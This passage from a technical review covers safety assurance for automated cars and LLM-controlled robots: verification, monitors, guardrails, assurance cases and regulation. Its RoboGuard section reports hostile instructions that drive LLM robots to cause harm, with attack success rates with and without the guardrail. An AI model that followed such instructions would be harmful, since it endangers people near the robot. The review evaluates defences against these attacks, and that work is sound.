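3. They fitted a smooth curve of detection rate against distance and widened each interval by the change in the curve across the bin. If the curve went from 0.60 to 0.68 across a bin, they extended the interval by 0.08 at each end.

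PRISM calculated a range for the probability of safety from the resulting interval Markov decision process. Cleaveland and colleagues then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 runs (66%).

Their range included the observed safety rate for every bin width tested. An earlier method, which used the detection frequencies without intervals, gave a wrong range every time. Their own method without step 3 was right only for narrow bins. This is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty in the data is necessary in practice. However, the ranges get wide when the bins are large, and smaller bins contain less data, so designers have to find a compromise.

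The proof that the model is conservative assumes that the fitted curve captures the largest change within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues found this largely true in their experiments but did not prove it. The binomial intervals also assume that the images are independent, but each drive produced about 360 of them and neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. All the images show the same red car, so the experiment did not test other vehicles, such as a grey lorry.

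### Checking a model in a new environment

In August 2025, Peper and colleagues tested their method for estimating whether an interval model still fits a new environment. For each state, they start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, update these probabilities with data from the new environment, and calculate the probability that the true rates lie within the model's intervals.

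One of Peper and colleagues' examples is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image. They divided position and speed into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images for each tile. They then used a model checker to find the lowest probability of reaching the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps.

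The reported probability is 0.9991 for two starting states, position 0.2 at speed 0.07 and position 0.3 at speed 0.06. Both states are close to the goal, and 0.07 is the car's top speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations, the car would reach the goal in three or four steps even if it pushed backwards the whole time, so the result provides almost no evidence about the vision network. A test from the valley floor, where the car normally starts, would depend much more on the network, but the reported results don't include one.

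In their other example, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. This example is more informative about new environments. Under the model, the agent was guaranteed to succeed in at least 58% of runs. In four sets of runs in the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the estimated probability that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large constant error in the target's estimated position, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, and the estimated probability that the model fitted was zero in all ten.

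The method clearly detected these large shifts. Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they could not be sure whether the model still applied, but a car maker would need the most help with those. A slight change in headlight design that makes the detector miss one more car in a thousand is much harder to notice than a fog bank that blinds the camera.

They also summarise the fit generously. Each state has its own probability that the model fits, and their theoretical guarantee covers the lowest of these values. In the experiments they used the median, because some states had too little data for a useful minimum. The median could be high even if the model were badly wrong in almost half the states. For the rear car, these might include every gap below 30 m.

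The guaranteed probability also depends heavily on tile size. In the target example, reducing the tile width from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed probability from 0.067 to 0.695 for the same agent. A low result may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

### Monitoring assumptions during operation

A model's assumptions may fail on the road even if the model was checked before deployment. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) gave each assumption a monitor that continuously estimates the probability that the assumption is true. They then combined the estimates into one confidence that the safety proof applies.

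Suppose the rear car's monitors give a probability of 0.95 that the front car will stay within its braking limit and 0.90 that the distance readings are accurate. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.855 that both assumptions hold. Because both must hold, assuming independence has little effect on the result, and errors in the individual estimates matter more.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea on the mountain car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin. Each system had two assumptions, one about its state and one about whether its recent behaviour matched the model. To measure how well a monitor predicted safety, they calculated how often it would give higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, which would be 50% of the time if it were guessing.

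| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 70% | 80% |
| Match with the model only | 67% | 66% |
| Product of the two | 78% | 82% |

The combined monitor predicted safety better than either of its parts, though only slightly better than the state monitor for the underwater vehicle. It also overestimated the chance of safety, by about 18 percentage points at some confidence levels. Making the individual monitors more cautious corrected this for the underwater vehicle but not for the mountain car, where predictions above 90% remained too high. A car would rely most on those predictions, because at lower values it would already be slowing down.

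In these experiments, a violated assumption usually led to failure. The mountain car succeeded in only 18% of such cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%. The link between violations and failure would be weaker for a rear car that keeps a longer gap than it needs, since it would usually avoid a crash even if the front car braked slightly harder than assumed. An assumption monitor would then raise many false alarms, and passengers might find the resulting braking intolerable.

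### What a test on real roads would require

All these experiments simulated the vehicle's movement and combined a mathematical model of the vehicle with measured or assumed error rates. The TaxiNet studies used a real network but modelled the aircraft as a simple set of rules for moving between a few positions. None of the studies compared a calculated probability of safety with the safety record of a deployed system.

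Cleaveland and colleagues' comparison would be difficult to repeat on real roads with any car safe enough to sell. They needed only 500 runs because their car crashed in two-thirds of them. If a car crashed once in a million approaches, engineers would need several million to check the prediction.

The numbers that go into the calculation would be much easier to check. A fleet could record how often its detector misses a vehicle at each distance, whether the misses come in runs, and how often the radar's error exceeds its specified limit in dry weather. These events are common enough to count within weeks, provided some of the cars carry a more accurate instrument for comparison. If the measured rates differed from the assumed ones, engineers would know which part of the model to correct. Even if the rates matched, the model could still leave out a kind of accident.

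## Experiments with language models that plan for or control robots

In some robots, a language model chooses the actions. It may write a plan in words or code, which ordinary software then carries out. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. Nobody can prove much about how these models compute their outputs, so most experimenters leave the model unchanged and constrain what the robot does with its output.

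### Why one instruction can produce different actions

A language model produces text by randomly drawing one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

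The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ. After the researchers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%.

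Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the accuracy of four small models varied at temperature zero across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The largest standard deviation in a model's score was 9.15 percentage points, on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which is equivalent to fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed the variation on the smaller set.

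*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. Engineers can repeat the random draws by fixing the starting value of the random-number generator, but removing the numerical effects is a separate task that requires changes to the server (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Engineers can replay a repeatable model's failures, but the model can still be wrong. If it mistakes a stationary lorry in fog for an empty road, it will do so whenever it receives that image. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) set the language model's temperature to zero, and the simulated household robot it controlled still acted unsafely in 40.63% of runs. A figure like this depends mostly on which tasks and surroundings the experimenters chose, so anyone who quotes it as a probability has to state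 how the experimenters selected the tasks, even if the model is perfectly repeatable.

### Checking a plan against written rules

One way to constrain a planner is to express the safety rules in temporal logic and check each action before the robot carries it out. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate English rules such as "never pick up the phone" into formulas, which software then turned into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves. If the planner proposed an action that would break a rule, a monitor blocked it and explained why, and the planner tried again.

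They tested this on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did the planning.

| Version | Safe runs, rules about rooms | Safe runs, rules about objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner not told the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Expert-worded rules in the planner's prompt | 54% | 62% |
| Monitor with unchecked translations | 84% | 94% |
| Monitor with translations checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

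The planner in the top row was not given the rules, so the second row is a fairer baseline. The 100% result was almost guaranteed, because the simulator gave the monitor the true state of every object and experts had confirmed the formulas. It shows that the software works, but is little evidence about the risk in a real home. The third row, which used unchecked translations, is more informative. The robot broke a rule in 16% of runs in one set and 6% in the other.

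The team also ran two tasks on a real four-legged Spot robot, with up to ten rules and two runs of each task. With checked formulas, every run was safe, compared with 34% of runs when the rules were only in the prompt. The planner ran at temperature zero in every run.

This guarantee is deterministic. It covers every plan the language model could write, as long as the formulas express what the designers meant and the robot has correct information about its surroundings. If a sensor reports that the fridge is closed when it is open, the monitor will apply the rule to incorrect information.

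*Safety Chip* needs an expert to check each formula, which is impractical when the rules depend on where the robot is. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) automates this step in a system called RoboGuard. The designers write a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific formulas. If the plan violates the formulas, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies them.

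The main tests used hostile instructions meant to make the robot cause harm. In simulation, the researchers ran 210 evaluations for each type of attack. The most effective attack succeeded in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could see the internal states of the safeguard and the map, they succeeded in 5.2% of cases. All the harmless tasks in the comparison still went through. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of 35 hostile instructions from 100% to 0%. If the trials were independent, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate with RoboGuard would be 8.2%, but the instructions were rewordings of seven basic requests, so the real uncertainty is larger.

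Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. That part of the guarantee is deterministic, but a language model wrote the formulas, and the theorem doesn't cover its mistakes. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In one set of simulated environments, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when this model reasoned step by step, and 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly. Raising its temperature from 0 to 0.5 made no difference with reasoning, but doubled the attack success rate to 25.7% without it.

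Both language models in RoboGuard were GPT-4o, from 2024, so the rates do not describe current models. Even with a better model, RoboGuard would still depend on an accurate map. Bensalem and colleagues add that neither *Safety Chip* nor RoboGuard separately checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain.

### A barrier function beneath the model

Temporal-logic rules about rooms and objects do not stop an arm from knocking over a glass on its way to a plate. For this, researchers have placed a control barrier function, which changes a command only as much as safety requires, between a vision-language-action model and the arm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a system, AEGIS, which works as follows:

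1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the object most likely to be in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and a depth camera supplies points on its surface.
3. Software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper.
4. The filter adjusts each command so that the two ellipsoids stay apart.

Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper will never hit the object, assuming that the system has identified the right object and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Their procedure can violate the second assumption because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre before fitting the ellipsoid. This is meant to remove stray measurements, but it could also remove the ends of a long, thin object.

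They also created a simulated benchmark of 32 scenes with 50 episodes each. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran an adapted version of AEGIS on it and on a second benchmark in which most of the objects move. Agarwal's own filter uses five ellipsoids, which also cover the wrist and forearm, and follows the object through the camera image. All three versions used the same vision-language-action model, π0.5.

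| Collisions | No filter | AEGIS | Five ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still objects, 1,600 episodes | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| Mostly moving objects, 3,744 episodes | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |

A filter with a safety theorem thus failed in almost a third of episodes with stationary objects. This count is strict because it includes any episode in which the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been, even if the robot never touched it. When only recorded contacts are counted, the five-ellipsoid filter reduced the rate on the second benchmark from 53.9% to 13.2%, which is still far from what the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold.

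Better perception would solve only part of the problem. When an object moved 300 mm from its starting place, Agarwal's filter had a collision rate of 22.4%. With the object's exact shape and movement, which no real robot would have, the rate was still 18.4%. Agarwal lists several ways the system departs from the theorem's conditions. The equations omit the object's speed and only approximate how the arm's links move, and no ellipsoid covers the elbow or upper arm. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software carries out the original, unfiltered one, even if another command would be less dangerous.

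The filter also guarded the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, because the model that names the hazard used a plausible but incorrect phrase. These errors barely affect the overall collision rate, but the same phrase caused all six, so a robot that worked beside the misnamed object every day might repeat the error.

Results also differ widely between scenes, which averages don't show. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for individual scenes of the first benchmark. In one group of eight scenes, AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scene, and the paper's own method did so in 46% to 100%.

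Agarwal also tested the five-ellipsoid filter on a real arm on four tasks, with four episodes of each. A person moved an obstacle by hand across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. If the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The filter helps, but the sample is too small to show that it is safe, since the exact 95% upper bound on the contact rate is about 42%. The arm completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

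### Asking a person for help

Besides applying filters and rules to the actions a model proposes, a robot can use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to act. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to make this decision. The planner lists several possible next actions and assigns a probability to each. The robot keeps the actions with probabilities above a threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

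Engineers set the threshold using calibration tasks for which people have marked the correct action. Suppose there are 99 tasks and the engineers want the kept actions to include the correct one 90% of the time. They sort the probabilities that the planner gave the correct actions, from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, and the planner gives "bring the blue cup" 0.55, "bring the green cup" 0.30 and "bring the glass" 0.15, the first two actions remain, so the robot asks.

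This guarantee is probabilistic and holds even if the planner is poor, although the robot then asks for help more often. As usual with conformal prediction, the new tasks must resemble the calibration tasks. The list must also contain a correct action, and the person must choose it. Engineers have to recalibrate if they replace the language model.

The 90% success rate also counts all errors equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong cup or leaves the gas on, so it is a poor measure of harm. Some machines also cannot wait for an answer; the rear car, for example, would have to brake instead of asking.

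A later method, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), applies the idea to translating English instructions into temporal-logic formulas. It builds each formula step by step and asks for help when it is unsure of a step. Engineers can choose the share of formulas that should be correct, though this again requires new instructions to resemble the calibration set. This would address the main weakness of *Safety Chip* without requiring an expert to check every formula.

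### Predicting violations from earlier runs

A monitor that enforces a rule against collisions may detect the danger too late for the robot to stop. ProbGuard (first called Pro2Guard) estimates the risk earlier. Engineers describe the robot's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software counts how often each situation leads to each of the others in recorded runs, and builds a Markov chain from these counts. During operation, it looks up the probability of staying safe from the current situation. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

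Wang and Wei tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, but largely by preventing the robot from doing anything useful. The warning was a better compromise, since it cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. But it works only if the language model acts on it. The Markov chain also describes how the robot behaved without warnings, and warnings change that behaviour, so the chain's probabilities may be wrong.

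A theorem gives conditions under which the learned chain's probability of staying safe is close to the true one. The household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the experiment used 30 per task. The method can therefore offer a probabilistic guarantee in principle, but these results do not have one. More runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something relevant, such as a failed attempt to turn off the stove that changes what the robot does next.

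The same monitor also ran on Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. It warned before every violation in seven simulated scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe drives tested, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 20 m/s to travel about 7 m. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, which also caused false alarms in every safe scenario.

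### Language models that write specifications

*Safety Chip* and RoboGuard both rely on a language model to turn ordinary language into formulas. Engineers would also like to use such models when designing a system, because writing formal requirements by hand takes time and training. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine aerospace control problems from Lockheed Martin, with 58 requirements in English. Their tool, SpecVerify, gave each requirement and the program's code to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which wrote conditions for an automatic checker to test.

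Of the 58 conditions, 46 (79.3%) were logically equivalent to ones that specialists had written earlier. The specialists had formalised only 54 of the requirements, so the comparable figure is 46 of 54, or 85%. The model misunderstood some requirements and swapped the order of two others, so each of those two conditions tested the wrong requirement. An OpenAI model from the same period did much worse, and 23 of its conditions contained errors that kept them from working.

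Some of the differences were not clearly the model's fault. In one case, the specialists had added the assumption that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the requirements document never mentions, and the model left it out. The assumption is true of any aircraft, but the proof may need it, and a model that translates only the document's text will omit it. In another case, the document described a voting system incorrectly, and the model followed the document. The specialists had also mistakenly connected part of a condition to a constant zero, which could have hidden a real fault.

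The checker reached a result for 27 of the 58 requirements (46.5%), the same number as NASA's established tool, CoCoSim. Most of the others failed because the calculation took too long. Wang and colleagues also found an error in a routine that picks the middle of three sensor values. The routine averages the values and picks the one closest to the average. If one sensor fails and reports an enormous number, the average is enormous too, and after rounding, the other two values appear equally far from it. The routine can then pick the wrong one. CoCoSim missed this error because it used exact fractions, which don't need rounding. An emergency-braking system that used this method to find the median of three distance readings would have the same weakness, even though a proof with exact numbers would succeed.

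Newer models probably make fewer translation errors, but even a low error rate for each rule is not enough when the proof depends on every rule being right. If the rear car had five rules and a model translated each correctly with probability 0.95, the union bound would guarantee only a 75% chance that all five were correct. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking generated specifications for correct syntax, consistent types and internal contradictions, tracing each back to a requirement, and comparing it with how the system actually behaves. The syntax, type and contradiction checks can be automated, which makes them the easiest, but they are also the weakest. "Brake when the gap is more than 25 m" would pass all three because it is grammatical, uses the right units and contradicts nothing. A person would have to compare it with the original requirement, or watch the car brake on an empty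 road, to notice that it is the opposite of what the designers meant.

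## How assurance cases combine proofs and probabilities

A proof about the braking rule, a count of test failures and a judgement about other drivers each support only part of the claim that the rear car is safe. In an assurance case, the manufacturer explains how they combine to support the whole claim and submits the argument to someone who can reject it.

Assurance cases grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed rules. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety observed that detailed regulations encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Britain then began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) traces the form of the argument to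 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work, and much of its spread to the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988.

### A small case for the rear car

A case starts from a claim, a statement that could be true or false. An argument explains why some smaller claims support it, and evidence, such as a proof or a test report, supports the smallest claims. The context says where the claims apply. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without supporting it. For the rear car, a short case might look like this:

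| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Dry motorway, daylight, one lane, both cars at 20 m/s | The designers' choice |
| Main claim | The rear car avoids a collision in at least 99.8% of the front car's brakings | The argument below |
| Argument | A collision requires at least one of the proof's conditions to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of theirs | Union bound |
| Claim 1 | The braking rule prevents a collision if all the limits in claims 2 to 4 hold | Computer-checked proof |
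| Claim 2 | The distance reading is accurate to 1 m in at least 99.9% of brakings | 3,000 test brakings with no larger error |
| Claim 3 | The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² in at least 99.99% of brakings | Traffic records |
| Claim 4 | The rear car's brakes and reaction time stay within their limits in at least 99.99% of brakings | Suppliers' failure rates |
| Assumption | The tests and records resemble the roads where customers will drive | None |

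The proof adds nothing to the calculated risk. The other three claims allow failures in 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.01% of brakings, which add up to 0.12%, so the main claim follows with a small margin. One possible collision in about every 800 brakings would be far too many for a real car. Most of the calculated risk comes from claim 2, which the designers could improve only with many more tests or a second sensor. The limit in claim 3 is one of the quantities that designers are to state under IEEE 2846.

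Researchers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that most companies write them as ordinary text so that engineers don't have to learn a notation. The text can be ambiguous and hard to navigate, especially when it is long. A typical case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, according to Chen and colleagues.

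### Checking the steps and looking for gaps

A computer can check some of the argument. In Chen and colleagues' tool, Trusta, engineers attach a formula to each claim, and a solver tests whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. Suppose the rear car's designers had written that a measured gap of 40.4 m is enough. The reading may be wrong by 1 m, so the true gap could be 39.4 m, and the solver would return this as a counterexample. To allow for the error, the measured gap has to be at least 41.4 m. ScenicProver, the tool for combining proofs with simulations, also produces arguments whose steps a computer can check.

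No solver can determine whether the designers have interpreted the evidence correctly. Assurance 2.0, the method in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), therefore splits each use of evidence into a "measured" claim about what the engineers observed and a "useful" claim about what it implies. For the rear car, the measured claim is that no reading in 3,000 test brakings was wrong by more than 1 m. The useful claim is that at least 99.9% of readings on customers' roads will be that accurate. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one depends on the statistical method and on the unsupported assumption in the last row of the table, so a reviewer who worries about distribution shift can object to that specific step.

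Reviewers also search for what Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, reasons a claim or argument might be wrong. One defeater for the small case is the third car that cuts in 5 m ahead, because the proof assumes an adequate gap at the start. The designers could add a claim about how often this happens, exclude such events from the main claim, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. If they exclude them, the case becomes valid again but provides less evidence about whether the car is safe to sell.

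### Random failures and design faults

Claim 4 rests on a failure rate from a supplier. Safety standards accept such rates for hardware but not for software. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, distinguishes random hardware failures, which occur at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the system's design, software, manufacture or maintenance. At its highest safety level, the standard allows equipment in continuous use between one dangerous random failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, sets a target of less than one random failure per 100 million hours at its highest level.

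For systematic failures, both standards instead prescribe working methods, such as reviews, coding rules and types of testing, and require more of them at higher levels. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, takes the same approach. Rushby (2017) lists 71 objectives for DO-178C's most critical level, and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels down.

Assurance cases treat hardware wear and software mistakes differently. A manufacturer can run 10,000 valves at once and count how many wear out. Running 10,000 copies of a program doesn't give a comparable failure rate, because every copy contains the same mistake, as both of Ariane 5's guidance units did. How often the mistake causes a failure depends on how often the triggering input occurs.

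The weakness of this approach is that, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) observe in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, engineers know very little about how such processes affect safety even on average, and generally nothing about their effect on a particular system. Yet regulators accept software developed under the strictest aircraft guidance in functions that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. That target is based on a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10 million hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can be allowed a rate of about one in a billion hours. No comparable calculation derives the guidance's 71 objectives from that rate.

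### Why a vision network fits neither category

A vision network's mistakes are systematic by definition, because the network does not wear out and, if the software is repeatable, makes the same error whenever it receives the same image. But the prescribed methods assume that engineers can trace requirements to particular lines of code. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that developers make conventional software safe by specifying requirements, whereas the safety of a learned component depends on the training examples they choose. Engineers therefore have no line of code to review that specifies what a lorry looks like.

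Engineers can measure a network's error rate as they would the rate of random valve failures, but the network's rate changes with the scene. TaxiNet, for example, made many more errors on dark images than on bright ones. A second copy of the network will make the same error on the same dark image, so it doesn't provide the backup that a second valve can when the first wears out.

ISO 21448 partly fills this gap for cars by covering hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. However, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together as insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and recommends adding UL 4600, among other standards.

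UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it. It lists many topics the case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For claim 3, the indicator would be the share of front-car brakings above 8 m/s². If the fleet recorded five in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000, the claim would be false, and the manufacturer would know before any collision.

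ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Besides random hardware errors and systematic errors, it includes "output insufficiencies", where a component works as its developers built it but its output is inadequate. The network's failures to detect cars belong to this third category. The standard calls for safety requirements for the component, controls on the data, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

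AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed instructions for one learned component. Engineers work through six stages and produce part of the safety case at each one. For the rear car's distance network, they would:

1. Set the scope, which is measuring the distance to the car ahead on dry motorways in daylight.
2. Derive safety requirements for the network, such as accuracy to 1 m in 99.9% of brakings.
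3. Gather data and justify that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of model.
5. Verify it, using data that its developers did not see.
6. Integrate it into the car and check that the earlier assumptions hold there.

With AMLAS, a reviewer can find out why the designers believe their photographs cover enough kinds of lorry, but must still judge whether they do. There are also few examples to help with that judgement. Sivakumar and colleagues complain that researchers who propose safety-case methods for machine learning often do not publish a complete case, or evidence that a real network satisfies the claims.

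### What the law required in 2026

All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 requires a safety case, but a manufacturer does not break the law merely by ignoring the standard.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two instruments that require a safety case. The first is a Global Technical Regulation, which binds a manufacturer only after a country has written it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its requirements, which are a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after sale, and validation by simulation, track tests and real driving. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for approving vehicles on the basis of a safety case, but was not yet in force. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs,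 a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Officials were still working on the details late in the year, and a November entry on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists guidance on how to structure the case.

The European Union already had binding rules in Regulation 2022/1426 (EUR-Lex), which requires documentation showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios. This documentation is close to a safety case in substance. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Act still needed secondary legislation and that its technical requirements would probably follow the UN's.

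The United States had no federal requirement for a safety case. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop one and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require manufacturers to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In July, the administration was separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

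### A backup that may be perfect

A safety case may cover a main system that has been tested but can still fail, and a simple backup that its designers have proved correct. To calculate the risk of the pair, an approval authority has to combine a failure rate with a proof. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how to do this. Their interest came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so the assessors required only that it fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that one might believe it has no design faults.

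As with the camera and radar, multiplying the failure rates of two such systems can badly understate the risk. Suppose two braking systems each fail in 1 emergency in 1,000, but only in thick fog, which is present in 1% of emergencies. Each then fails in 10% of foggy emergencies. Even if their failures in fog are unrelated, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 emergencies, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

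Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different number for the simple system. They call the main system A and the simple one B, and they ask how likely B is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. Their argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. A failure therefore requires that A fails in this emergency and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
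3. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its designers finished it. That fact gives no information about whether A will fail in this particular emergency, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails in 1 emergency in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most 1 in 100,000. Fog doesn't affect this bound, because step 2 already allows for an imperfect B failing in every emergency in which A fails.

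The 1 in 100 could describe how often a team working this way on this kind of problem would produce a faulty system, though it is easy to misread as a failure rate. Every car of one model has the same B, so if the fleet meets a million emergencies, there is a 99% chance of no double failures and a 1% chance of as many as 1,000. The average is at most 10, but no manufacturer would actually see 10. A regulator who wants to avoid fleet-wide disasters might reasonably consider this 1% chance separately.

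### What the product still assumes

In practice, assessors do not know either probability exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that something common to both systems defeats them. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, partly because British nuclear assessors do not accept claims below that level for common causes. The total becomes

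*C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. The common cause soon dominates. If better evidence reduced both other probabilities to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

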